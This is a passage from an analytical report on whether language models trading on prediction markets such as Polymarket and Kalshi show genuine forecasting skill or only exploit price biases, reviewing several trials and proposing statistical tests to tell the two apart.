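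They then simulated a bet on each of 1,265 Polymarket questions that the model had not trained on. The simulation bought one YES contract if the forecast was above the last traded price and one NO contract if it was below, paying 1 cent more than the last price to allow for fees and slippage. The main version of the model spent $433 and made $52. OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, made $39 on the same questions.

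The trained model was less accurate than the market price, with a Brier score of 0.190 against 0.151. It is another example of a forecaster that can profit without being more accurate than the price.

Almost all of this profit came from contracts priced between 40 and 60 cents, which returned about 20%, rather than from buying favourites. At prices outside that range, the model's bets did no better than the prices implied. The model leaned strongly towards the cheaper side, paying an average of 34 cents per contract, whereas choosing sides at random would have cost 51 cents on average. It won only 38% of its bets.

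Luck is also an unlikely explanation for the $52 profit. Before the extra cent, each bet gains or loses the gap between the price and the outcome. The market's Brier score, 0.151, is the average square of that gap, so a typical gain or loss is √0.151, or 39 cents. If the 1,265 bets are unrelated, the standard error of the total is about $14, which puts the profit nearly four standard errors above zero.

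The simulated prices are a bigger concern. The model made 4.1 cents a contract after paying 1 cent above the last price, so it would have made nothing if it had to pay about 5 cents above that price in a real market. Spreads of 2 to 5 cents are common, according to Zhang and colleagues, and the last price in a thin market may be hours old.

Some headlines may also have revealed the outcome. Turtel and colleagues found them through the search service Exa with a date limit. When Tao and colleagues tested Exa's date filter on 60 settled questions, the search results nearly stated the outcome for 92% of them. Given those results, Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Brier score of 0.080.

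Turtel and colleagues used another model to remove questions with leaked information, and their score of 0.190 suggests that it caught most leaks. But a leaked answer is worth about 50 cents on a 50-cent contract, so roughly 130 leaks, a tenth of the test questions, could account for the whole profit. The untrained version of the model also made money. The market may have neglected useful news, but leaks or old prices would also have helped every model, including the untrained one.

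### Six models with $10,000 each

Zhang and colleagues ran their test, called Prediction Arena, from 12 January to 9 March 2026. The six models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices, spreads, settlement rules, a list of its positions, and a summary of its recent wins and losses. It could then search the web, write notes for later and trade. No model could put more than 15% of its account into one market.

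The models could only accept existing offers, so they always traded as takers. On Kalshi they chose from 29 series of contracts, such as the daily high temperature in New York. From 9 February they also traded on Polymarket, where they could search the whole exchange.

In the table, the win rate is the share of positions held to settlement that made money.

| Model | Kalshi trades | Kalshi return | Kalshi win rate | Polymarket trades | Polymarket return | Polymarket win rate |
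|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | −16.0% | 30.9% | 95 | −0.09% | 10.5% |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | 424 | −20.0% | 51.9% | 18 | −1.85% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | −20.5% | 48.0% | 127 | −0.42% | 43.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | −25.9% | 41.0% | 86 | −2.68% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | −30.5% | 28.8% | 155 | −1.81% | 14.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | −30.8% | 15.4% | 0 | 0% | none |

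Together the models lost $14,368 of their $60,000 on Kalshi. Their losses on Polymarket were much smaller, but this is weak evidence that they traded better there, because the returns are a percentage of the whole account, including cash. A model that keeps 95% of its money in cash and loses a fifth of the rest is down only 1%. Zhang and colleagues do not report how much of each Polymarket account was invested.

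The two periods also differ. Zhang and colleagues say that the Kalshi accounts lost 22.6% on average during the weeks when the models also traded on Polymarket, but this is hard to reconcile with their tables. The average account was already down 13.8% on 14 February, and the final balances imply that by 9 March it had lost about 12% of what remained.

### Why a win rate says little without prices

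Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of its settled positions on Polymarket but lost money. It made only 18 trades, so it must have won either 5 of 7 settled positions or 10 of 14. Suppose it bought seven contracts at 85 cents each. They would cost $5.95, and five wins would pay $5, a loss of 16%. At 60 cents each, the same five wins would have made a 19% profit.

GLM-4.7 won only 10.5% of its settled positions on Polymarket but almost broke even. If those contracts had cost 10 cents each, that win rate would have been slightly profitable.

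Unequal stakes can also make the win rate a poor guide to the return. Grok 4.20's largest loss on a settled Kalshi position was $927.64, nearly half of its total Kalshi loss. The win rate also leaves out positions that the model sold before settlement.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that some models did better than others mainly because their first purchase in a market was more accurate. The Kalshi win rates partly support this, since the two models with the lowest win rates also lost the most. But GLM-4.7 lost the least despite having only the fourth-highest win rate, and six models are too few to establish a pattern.

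### What the Kalshi models bought

Zhang and colleagues recorded the price and side of every trade but did not break down the results by either. The win rates still show that the models were not mainly holding strong favourites. A trader who buys contracts above 90 cents and holds them to settlement should win about nine times in ten, but no model won more than 52% of its settled positions on Kalshi.

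Only 19% to 32% of the early sales made a profit. One would expect a larger share if the models had lowered their win rates by selling favourites that had risen to 99 cents and keeping the losers.

Between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions were in weather contracts, because these settle daily. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their Kalshi test was largely a test of weather forecasting. Weather contracts are also poorly suited to exploiting the usual bias, since Le's estimates and Qiu and Qiu's study both suggest that weather favourites are overpriced shortly before settlement. A model that bought them would probably have lost money too.

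Some of the losses may have come from trading costs. The models closed between 51% and 83% of their positions before settlement. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that buys at 50 cents when the best bid is 48. If it sells immediately, it loses 2 cents to the spread and, under Kalshi's formula, about 3.5 cents in taker fees on the two trades, for a total of 11% of the purchase price. A model that did this twice with all its money, spread over several markets, would lose about a fifth of its account.

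Several models lost close to that amount, but the published figures do not show how much of the loss came from costs and how much from bad forecasts. Most models lost money on average when they sold early, and positions held to settlement tended to do better. This comparison could mislead, because a model may sell early when bad news arrives.

### A profit that disappeared

A few profitable weeks are little evidence that a model will keep making money. In a 23-day run before the main test, Grok 4.20 made 10.9% over 112 trades. Zhang and colleagues call this the only profitable real-money run on Kalshi in any of their evaluations. In the main test, Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% by 6 February, after 17 days of correct weather and financial predictions. On 11 February it lost 9% in about five hours when several related positions settled against it, and it finished the test down 20%.

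Zhang and colleagues also tested four newer models in March, for only three days and with simulated money. On Polymarket, Gemini 3.1 Pro made 6.0% over 76 trades and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10.1% over 59 trades. On Kalshi, GPT-5.4 made 1.2% over five trades. Zhang and colleagues warn that chance alone could explain a difference of 5 percentage points in such a short test. The simulated orders also filled without needing a counterparty.

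### From $200 to $360.67

Gu and colleagues deployed Gemini 3 Pro on Kalshi for 26 trading days. The model could search the web, and its prompt included current market data. Every two hours, the system looked for contracts due to close in 2 to 14 days and asked the model for a probability for each. It did not trade if the forecast fell between the best bid and the best offer. Otherwise it followed the Brier rule described earlier, buying more contracts the further the forecast was from the price, and adjusted the position as prices and forecasts changed.

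The system placed its orders at the best offer and cancelled whatever had not filled by the next round. This avoided paying more than the best price, but only 236 of its 396 orders filled. The trades covered 129 markets and 2,657 contracts. Fees were $26.31, about a seventh of the profit before fees.

The 80% return depended on a few trades. Without the three best and three worst, it falls to 24%. If both percentages are of the starting $200, those six trades contributed about $112 of the $160.67 profit.

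Gu and colleagues also report an annualized Sharpe ratio of 3.35, based on daily returns. That is high for an investment fund, but over 26 days it means the average daily return was only about 0.9 standard errors above zero. Their 90% confidence interval is 0.90 to 6.12. The usual approximation gives a much wider one, about −3 to 9.5, so the trial may not rule out luck.

The profit was also much larger than the model's own forecasts implied. Gu and colleagues attribute 72 percentage points of the 80% return to the score advantage and 8 to the distance between forecasts and prices. By their formula, a forecaster whose probabilities are exactly right should earn twice the distance term, or about 17%. The comparison is rough, because they weighted the live trades differently and the system often sold before settlement. But the size of the gap suggests that events turned out unusually well for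 the system's positions.

Gu and colleagues describe two successful trades. One was on whether the US president would sign an executive order between 19 and 25 April. The model identified the order in the news as dating from 18 April, a day too early to count. Its output also suggested that other traders might have confused the dates, and the system bought 35 NO contracts at 37 cents each. The president signed no orders that week, and the system made $19.23.

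The other contract paid out on YES if the US oil reserve was above 415 million barrels on 1 April. The government had announced a large release of oil, so YES had fallen to 12 cents. The model worked out that the official count took place at 7 a.m. on a Friday, too early to include the first deliveries. The system bought 81 YES contracts and sold them the next day at 87 cents, a gain of $60.75. Earlier trades in the same market had lost money, so the net profit was $45.65. The purchase was on 30 March, before the stated trial period of April and May, so it is unclear whether the $160.67 includes this profit.

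In both cases, the system bought the side that was priced as unlikely, which is the opposite of exploiting the favourite-longshot bias. Gu and colleagues do not report profits by price or side for the whole trial. But fees averaged about 1 cent per contract, and under Kalshi's formula the fee is at most 0.63 cents on a contract priced above 90 cents or below 10, so the system must have done much of its trading at less extreme prices.

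The trial left out several kinds of market in which language models might do badly. It excluded contracts on whether someone would say a particular word, and the system stopped trading three hours before an event's outcome was due. Gu and colleagues also dropped a contract on the month's top AI model because its rules did not specify a ranking, but they do not say whether the system had already traded it. One of the five authors works for Kalshi's research arm.

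### Selling early and seeing the price

Tao and colleagues' ForecastGym is a more controlled comparison, though it uses simulated money. On 14 September 2026 they selected 150 questions, 104 from Kalshi and 46 from Polymarket, all due to close within two weeks. They saved search results every two days while the questions were open, and gave these results to the models after most of the questions had settled. All four models had come out before the questions opened, so none could have learned the outcomes in training.

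In the main trading test, the models did not see prices. Whenever a forecast differed from the price by more than 5 percentage points, a simulated trader bought $1 of the side the model favoured, paying half the spread on top of the price, plus Kalshi's taker fee. Tao and colleagues calculated the profit both for selling at the next update, normally two days later, and for holding to settlement. The figures are cents per dollar staked, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

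| Model | Trades | Sold at next update | Held to settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 231 | −13.8 (−23.4 to −2.5) | −5.7 (−28.7 to +19.1) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 278 | −12.4 (−20.7 to −3.6) | −3.7 (−23.7 to +18.8) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 214 | −12.7 (−23.2 to −0.4) | −3.8 (−28.4 to +25.2) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 224 | −10.9 (−20.8 to +0.8) | −5.4 (−28.1 to +20.4) |

Every model did worse by selling early, partly because the seller pays half the spread again and a second fee. At a price of 50 cents, that fee alone is 3.5 cents per dollar staked. Tao and colleagues also found that prices tended to move further away from the models' forecasts, so a trader who sold after two days usually got a worse price.

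The losses from holding to settlement are too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but the accuracy scores suggest that the models had little information to trade on. Across all updates, the average of the four models' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.224, compared with 0.199 for the price. An equal mixture of the two scored 0.205, worse than the price alone. By the earlier formula, these scores imply that only about 2% of the models' disagreement with prices was right, compared with about a third for the AIA Forecaster.

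The test had almost no room for profits from extreme favourites. Tao and colleagues left out questions that started below 10% or above 90%, though prices could later move beyond those limits. Their trading rule also required a gap of more than 5 points, so it could never buy a contract at 95 cents or more, even if the model was certain it would win. The simulation did not buy contracts below 5 cents either, because one lucky 1-cent contract could have determined the total. Tao and colleagues do not report profits by price or side.

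In a separate test, Gemini 3.8 Flash received the prices and its own position, and chose when to buy, hold or sell. It could stake up to $1 at each update. It made 177 trades and lost 5.4 cents per dollar, a loss that was again too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Seeing the price made Gemini's forecasts more accurate. They moved about halfway to the price, and their Brier score improved by 0.018, though it was still 0.010 worse than the price's. But the forecasts almost always stayed on the same side of the price. If the price was 60 cents and Gemini's original forecast was 40%, the forecast might move to 50% after Gemini saw the price. That is still a reason to buy NO, and each NO contract earns or loses as much as before.

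A better rule for choosing and sizing trades might have helped. Wang and colleagues found that such rules improved results in a small replay of Polymarket decisions with the forecasts held fixed. But no sizing rule can make a profit if the forecasts are on the wrong side of the price as often as the right side and the trader pays trading costs.

### Trading agents for the public

In September 2026 the investing app Public launched a service that lets ordinary investors trade on Kalshi through AI agents, according to Grigera Naón (2026), in *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*. The service turns a customer's instructions into fixed trading rules, which the customer must approve and the agent must follow. Grigera Naón gives no returns for the service. Any profit would reflect the customer's rule more than the model's forecasting, since a rule such as "Buy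 when the price passes 90 cents" needs no forecast once it is running.

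## How can skill be told apart from exploiting the bias?

A language model's trading return depends on what it knows about the events, average errors in prices, and luck. To separate these, researchers can calculate what a trader who knew nothing about the events would have earned in the same markets. They then need to check whether the model beat that figure by more than chance would explain.

### Running a price-only rule beside the model

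The most direct test compares the model's profits with those of a rule that trades on price alone, such as buying every contract priced above 90 cents or buying NO in every market. The test should apply the rule to every market the model considered, at the time the model considered it, with the same offers, fees and stakes. That includes markets where the model declined to trade, because avoiding a bad purchase is one way to use information.

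Suppose NO is on sale at 92 cents in 100 unrelated markets. The rule buys all 100 and 94 win, a return of 2.2%. The model skips 20, including four of the six losing contracts, so it wins 78 of its 80 purchases and returns 6.0%. A model that skipped 20 at random would avoid at least four of the six losses only about 1.4% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that the model's choices reflect information about the events, even though every purchase was a favourite.

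Researchers should choose the rule before they see the outcomes. Otherwise they could try twenty rules and report the one that makes the model look best. They may also need more than one rule, because prices can be wrong on average in ways other than the favourite-longshot bias. In Bartlett and O'Hara's study of Kalshi contracts about particular companies and people, as reported by InGame, YES contracts trading at around 46 cents paid out only 21% of the time. Buying NO at 54 cents would therefore have gained 46% on average before costs, even though these contracts were not strong favourites. To show skill in those markets, a model would have to beat a rule of buying NO. Comparing it only with purchases above 90 cents would not reveal whether its profit came from this error.

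A price-only rule can also lose money. Qiu and Qiu's rule bought NO against weather longshots and lost 0.23% after fees, so a model that broke even on the same purchases would have beaten it.

### The "nothing ever happens" bot

The best-known bot for buying NO on Polymarket is Nothing Ever Happens, which the artist Sterling Crispin released in April 2026. Crispin argued that about 73% of Polymarket's markets settle NO. Protos' *This bot only bets 'No' on Polymarket* points out that this share alone does not make NO a good purchase. If NO costs 75 cents and wins 73.3% of the time, the buyer loses 2.3% on average.

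The bot therefore buys NO only at 65 cents or less. These contracts would return at least 13% if they won 73.3% of the time, as NO does across all markets. They probably win less often than that, because NO is cheap when traders think the event is fairly likely.

According to the headline of the Protos article, the bot's creator keeps losing money, but the article gives no trading record, only a mention of a dashboard that showed a portfolio of $2,859, mostly for demonstration. Polymarket also lists contracts that bundle several unlikely events and pay out if none of them happens. Two of these bundles lost, but two losses are too few to judge the strategy. The bot's record is therefore not useful as a benchmark, and researchers would have to use market data to calculate the return on buying NO.

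### Return in excess of similar contracts

A researcher who has only the model's trades, and not the markets it declined, can compare each purchase with the average return on similar contracts. Write *rᵢ* for the return on purchase *i*, *sᵢ* for the stake, and *Bᵢ* for the average return on contracts in the same price band, category and period before settlement. The excess return is

Σ *sᵢ*(*rᵢ* − *Bᵢ*) / Σ *sᵢ*.

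The benchmark should account for category and period because Le found that political prices were too close to 50 cents at most times before settlement, while weather prices were too extreme in the last day. If results were compared with the average for all 75-cent contracts, someone who bought political favourites at random would tend to look skilled, and someone who bought weather favourites at random on the last day would tend to look incompetent. The benchmark should also separate YES from NO contracts where people overpay for YES.

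Suppose a model buys NO on 100 unrelated events at 92 cents, and 95 of the contracts win. They cost $92 and pay $95, a return of 3.3%. If similar contracts returned 2%, the excess is 1.3%. With a win rate *w* and a price *q*, the standard error for *n* independent purchases is

√(*w*(1 − *w*)/*n*) / *q*.

The standard error here is √(0.95 × 0.05/100)/0.92, or about 2.4%, so the excess is only about half a standard error. A trader who picked similar contracts at random would win at least 95 out of 100 about 41% of the time.

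The calculation treats the 2% benchmark as exact. If it came from 1,000 independent contracts, its standard error would be about 0.8%, which would raise the standard error of the excess to 2.5%. Narrower categories make the comparison fairer, but each contains fewer contracts, so the benchmark becomes less reliable.

### How many trades are enough?

Favourites produce long winning runs without any skill. As noted earlier, twenty straight wins at a fair 95 cents happen 36% of the time. The return on one fairly priced contract has a standard deviation of √((1 − *q*)/*q*), which is 23% at 95 cents. To detect an average edge *e* at two standard errors, a trader needs about

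4(1 − *q*) / (*qe*²)

independent trades.

| Price | Trades to detect a 1% edge | Trades to detect a 5% edge |
|---|---|---|
| 95 cents | 2,100 | 84 |
| 80 cents | 10,000 | 400 |
| 50 cents | 40,000 | 1,600 |
| 20 cents | 160,000 | 6,400 |

Even with 2,100 trades, a trader who had a 1% edge at 95 cents would pass the test only about half the time. The trader would need about 4,000 trades to pass four times in five. Each of the six models in Prediction Arena made fewer than 900 trades on Kalshi.

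A large edge takes fewer trades to detect. Someone who bought 50-cent contracts with a 60% chance of winning would have a 20% edge, which could be detected in 100 independent trades. A small sample is therefore less of a problem when testing whether a model can find badly mispriced contracts than when testing whether it has a small advantage on favourites.

Testing many models makes lucky results more likely. If 18 models without skill traded unrelated markets, there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least one finished more than two standard errors above the benchmark. A researcher who picks the best model from a leaderboard should test it again on new events.

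### Grouping by parent event

These calculations assume that each trade is a separate test, but contracts under the same heading often win or lose together. Suppose a model buys NO on bitcoin reaching five different prices by Friday. A sharp rise could make all five purchases lose. If each event contains *m* purchases and the correlation between their outcomes is *ρ*, then *n* purchases provide as much evidence as

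*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones.

Suppose the 100 purchases at 92 cents in the example belong to 20 events, with five purchases each and a correlation of 0.8 between purchases in the same event. They then provide only as much information as 24 independent purchases, and the standard error rises from 2.4% to 4.9%.

Grouping can also reduce the standard error. If a model buys NO on five outsiders in an election, at most one outsider can win, so a loss on one bet guarantees a gain on the other four. With a 5% chance for each outsider, the correlation is about −0.05 and the standard error falls to 2.1%.

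Researchers can allow for both cases by adding up the profit within each parent event and measuring how much the totals vary between events. Another method is an event-level bootstrap, which builds thousands of samples by drawing whole events at random and recalculates the return for each sample. Qiu and Qiu did this for their 11,924 purchases of NO against weather longshots. These covered at most 310 events with no more than 11 temperature ranges each, so many contracts must have been bought more than once. The 95% confidence interval for the return after fees ran from −0.47% to +0.03%. Treating every purchase as independent would give an interval of about the same width, perhaps because the effects of the repeated purchases and the mutually exclusive ranges offset each other.

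A platform's headings may not capture all the links between contracts. In the data that Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe used, sports headings had an average of five contracts each, but crypto headings had only 1.2. Grouping by heading would therefore barely change the standard error for crypto trades, even though one fall in the price of bitcoin can decide contracts under dozens of headings. Those trades should also be grouped by asset and day.

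### A recalibrated price

Forecasts offer another way to test for event information, since they include the cases where the model did not trade. The benchmark should be a recalibrated price, fitted on markets that settled before the test began. Le's regression provides a simple method. If *L*(*x*) stands for the log odds, ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)), the recalibrated price *r* satisfies

*L*(*r*) = *a* + *bL*(*q*).

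The number *b* stretches or compresses prices around 50 cents. The number *a* shifts all prices in one direction, so a negative *a* corrects a general tendency to overpay for YES. A researcher can estimate both from earlier outcomes, separately for each category and period before settlement.

With Le's highest value of *b*, 1.83, and *a* at zero, a political contract priced at 75 cents has a recalibrated price of 88 cents. If that is right, a forecaster who says 88% for every such contract beats the raw price by about 0.017 on the Brier score without reading any news, but has no advantage over the recalibrated price.

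But recalibration does not always improve prices. Qiu and Qiu fitted a flexible curve to 1,585 weather events up to May 2026 and applied it to July's events. Their main accuracy measures improved only slightly, and no improvement was statistically significant. Most low and middle prices were already about right, and the large errors affected only a small group of expensive contracts. A forecaster who beat the raw price in those markets by a clear margin would probably have beaten the recalibrated price too.

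### Putting the price and the forecast in one regression

A forecast can contain event information even if it scores worse than the price. To look for it, researchers can predict outcomes from both at once. If *P* is the chance that the contract pays out and *f* is the model's forecast, the regression is

*L*(*P*) = *a* + *bL*(*r*) + *cL*(*f*).

If *c* is zero, the forecast adds nothing to the recalibrated price. If *c* is clearly positive when errors are grouped by parent event, the forecast helps distinguish between contracts that the benchmark treats alike.

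This regression can detect information in a model's forecasts with fewer questions than a comparison of Brier scores needs. Suppose prices are around 50 cents, and a model correctly moves each forecast 5 points up or down from the price. It takes about 1,600 independent questions to show at two standard errors that the model's Brier score beats the price's, but about 400 to show that its disagreements with the price contain some information. The regression needs fewer because it tests whether any of the disagreement is right, while a better Brier score requires more than half of it to be right.

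Using the raw price in the regression can give misleading results. Suppose political contracts at 75 cents win 88% of the time and those at 25 cents win 12% of the time, and a program forecasts 88% or 12% based only on the price. If the regression divides 100% of the weight between the raw price and the forecast, the forecast gets all of it, even though the program uses no other information about the events. If the recalibrated price is the benchmark instead, it is identical to the forecast, so the forecast adds nothing.

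Alur and colleagues used a regression to divide weight between their system's forecasts and the raw market price. The forecasts received about a third of the weight in liquid markets, but most of it on the market questions in ForecastBench, where adding the price made predictions slightly worse than the forecasts alone. The system had information that the ForecastBench prices lacked, or corrected an average error in them, or both. Repeating the regression with recalibrated prices would help to tell which.

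*Forecasting Future Language* (2026) reports a similar gain from combining the market price with a language model's forecast to predict which words company executives will use in earnings calls. Relevant text from outside the market also improved the model's forecasts substantially, which suggests that it was using some information about the events. But the price may already reflect everything the model learned from that text, so the regression is still necessary.

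The price and forecast must also come from the same moment, because an old price can make *c* positive just as it can create a false profit in a backtest.

### Raven-Agent

Raven-Agent, a Polymarket trading system that Wang and colleagues presented in July 2026, shows how hard it can be to apply these tests to a published record. Once its language model has made a forecast, fixed rules choose the trades and stake a quarter of the amount recommended by the Kelly criterion, a formula for maximising long-run growth. With a forecast *p* and a price *q*, the quarter stake as a share of the account is

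(*p* − *q*) / (4(1 − *q*)),

subject to limits on size and risk.

Wang and colleagues replayed the system's archived forecasts under five sets of trading rules. They valued unsettled positions at their current market price.

| Rule | Trades | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Trade every forecast above the price, $10 each | 58 | −10.7% |
| Same trades, larger stakes for larger disagreements | 58 | −55.5% |
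| Trade only disagreements above 5 points, $10 each | 48 | −9.3% |
| Raven-Agent's selection, $10 each | 42 | −4.7% |
| Raven-Agent's selection and stakes | 42 | +15.9% |

The last two rows use the same 42 trades, so the difference between a small loss and a $131 profit came entirely from the stakes. For a given gap between forecast and price, the Kelly formula gives larger stakes on favourites. If the forecast is 5 points above the price, a quarter-Kelly stake is 12.5% of the account at 90 cents and 1.8% at 30 cents. The profit could therefore have come partly from larger bets on favourites, though the size limits and the differences between forecasts may have changed that pattern.

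The forecasts were less accurate than forecasting 50% every time, which would have given a Brier score of 0.25. They scored 0.329 across the archive and 0.258 on the contracts the system selected. These scores give little reason to credit the profit to accurate forecasting, but they do not prove that the forecasts lacked useful information, because the archive mainly contains cases where the model disagreed with the market.

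Wang and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 3.8% to 30.0% for the return, calculated by resampling individual trades without grouping them by event. If the 42 trades were really 14 groups of three that won or lost together, the interval would widen to about −7% to +39%. The system limited how much it staked on one event, but links between contracts on oil or bitcoin prices could still widen the interval. A larger replay of 132 trades at equal stakes returned 5.9%, with an interval of −4.5% to +16.1%.

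Some evidence suggests that Raven-Agent looked for the favourite-longshot bias. In a report from 20 March 2026, it listed prices with "longshot-bias-style features" among the things it preferred in a market. All three of its recommendations that day were to buy NO, on oil reaching $100 a barrel, bitcoin falling to $65,000, and Benjamin Netanyahu leaving office by the end of June. In a later snapshot of its live account, all seven open positions were also on NO.

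But NO is sometimes the longshot. In the oil market, the system bought NO at 34.6 cents, when traders thought YES was more likely. It estimated an 82% chance of NO, partly because the contract depended on official settlement prices and not on brief peaks during the day. Whether or not it was right, this reasoning was specific to that event. The system rejected a similar bet against bitcoin falling to $55,000 because NO already cost 93.7 cents and seemed to offer little gain.

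The live account had made $53.92 on 20 predictions. Its return cannot be calculated without the amount staked, and 20 predictions would be too few to detect anything but a very large edge.

To find out where the profit came from, researchers would need the time, side, price, stake, forecast, fees, outcome and parent event for every trade, as well as the prices and outcomes for the markets the system passed over. The archive contains 222 candidate markets, so they could compare Raven-Agent with a rule that bought NO in all of them, and another that bought whichever side cost more than 90 cents. They should also check which orders would have filled, since the archive contains only 18 matched fills. If future trades vary as much as the 42 in the replay, it would take about 300 independent trades to detect an excess return of 5%. Wang and colleagues have released their replay scripts and derived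 tables, which would help.

### Skilled accounts on Polymarket

Roberto Gomez-Cram, Yunhan Guo, Theis Ingerslev Jensen and Howard Kung tested for skill on a much larger scale, using Polymarket trades from 2023 to 2025. The Jerusalem Post reports that their data cover 1.72 million accounts and 98,906 events. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes their method in detail.

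For each account, the test keeps the event, contract, price, size and time of every trade but randomly reverses the direction of some, so that a purchase becomes a sale. It treats an account's trades in the same event together to allow for related bets, such as buying Trump and selling Harris. After 10,000 repetitions, an account counts as skilled if its actual profit exceeds at least 95% of the simulated profits.

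| Group | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Skilled winners | 3.14% |
| Lucky winners | 29.0% |
| Unlucky losers | 61.4% |
| Unskilled losers | 6.4% |
| Market makers | 0.1% |

The skilled winners and market makers together received more than 30% of all gains. When the researchers randomly split the events into two sets, 44% of the accounts that counted as skilled in one set also counted as skilled in the other. Nechepurenko compares this with about 10% for equity fund managers in earlier studies.

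However, the test does not separate information about events from a habit of buying favourites. Suppose an account buys one 95-cent contract in each of ten unrelated events and wins all ten. Reversing any of the trades would turn a 5-cent gain into a 5-cent loss, so a simulation matches the actual profit only if it keeps all ten directions, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening. If the procedure works as Nechepurenko describes it, the account counts as skilled, even though someone who bought ten such contracts at fair prices would win them all about 60% of the time.

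The same problem affects longshot buyers. An account that buys ten 5-cent contracts and loses on all of them gets the test's worst possible result, so it counts as unskilled, even though losing all ten is the most likely outcome for any buyer.

An account can succeed in a second set of events without skill, because traders tend to repeat their habits. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that the tenth of accounts with the strongest past tendency to buy favourites made 15.1% of the next month's purchases at 90 cents or more. An account that keeps buying 95-cent contracts could pass the test twice by luck even if the contracts are fairly priced. If they are underpriced, the bias alone could be enough for it to pass in the long run.

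A better test for this purpose would keep the direction of each trade and simulate the outcomes. Each contract would pay out with a probability equal to its recalibrated price, and contracts in the same event would settle consistently. Under this test, twenty straight wins on contracts fairly priced at 95 cents would be unremarkable. If the recalibrated price were 98 cents, they would happen 67% of the time.

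Other findings suggest that many of the skilled accounts did have information about the events. Their trades predicted the next changes in price as well as the final outcomes. Gomez-Cram, in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, adds that they react to news the moment it arrives, which they would not do if they were only following a rule of buying favourites. Habitual favourite buyers also earned less than other people who bought favourites, so they are unlikely to account for most of the skilled group's profits.

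Della Vedova's study, whose abstract Quantpedia reproduces, found that no type of trader picked winners more often than the prices they paid implied. The two results can both be true, because Della Vedova compared broad groups such as retail and automated traders, and a few well-informed accounts could have little effect on their group's average.

Even a perfect test of this kind would not show how an account's owner was beating the market. Nechepurenko points out that the skilled group could include sports bettors who follow injury news, weather modellers and people with classified information. The test also misses anyone who makes only one informed bet, since the researchers require at least ten events for a reliable result. For this reason, they classified as lucky three accounts that made well-timed bets on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

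### Does correcting a biased price count as skill?

These tests measure whether a trader has information about the event, but correcting biased prices is arguably good forecasting too. If 75-cent political contracts win 88% of the time, then 88% is a better forecast than 75%, whether it came from polls or past prices. Human forecasters also use base rates, and it is accepted practice for a doctor to start a diagnosis from how common a disease is.

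Correcting for the bias can also take judgment. The usual rule would have lost money on weather favourites close to settlement and on many sports contracts, so a trader has to know where it applies and notice when it stops working. Similarly, Bartlett and O'Hara argue that market makers on Kalshi can profit without forecasting any single outcome better than the market, as long as they can predict how much other traders will overpay on average.

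The opposing view is that trading by a fixed rule does not show whether a model understands events. A program of a few lines can buy every contract above 90 cents without reading the questions. A thousand profitable trades from such a rule are good evidence that prices are biased, but not that the program can forecast elections or inflation. A model that works out the rule from past data has shown some ability to learn, but each later use of the rule is no further evidence of that ability.

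The boundary between skill and exploiting the bias is not sharp. Suppose a model knows that ministers under pressure resign less often than traders expect. This corrects an average error, but it is also knowledge about politics. The model's profit will look like event information if the benchmark treats all political contracts alike, but not if the benchmark has a separate category for resignations, because that category's average will already include the error. Researchers therefore have to decide how specific a pattern must be to count as understanding, and they should do so before they see the results.

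The right definition of skill depends on what the model is for. An investor can use profit from either skill or the bias, but should compare it with the profit from a simple rule, which costs much less to run than a language model. A newspaper that reports market prices as probabilities would benefit even from a model that only corrected the average errors in those prices.

A company that wants to know whether a supplier will fail, or a government department that wants to know whether a treaty will pass, often has no market price to correct. The narrower definition of skill is the useful one for them. They should look for a model whose forecasts add information to a recalibrated price, and then test it on questions without showing it any price.
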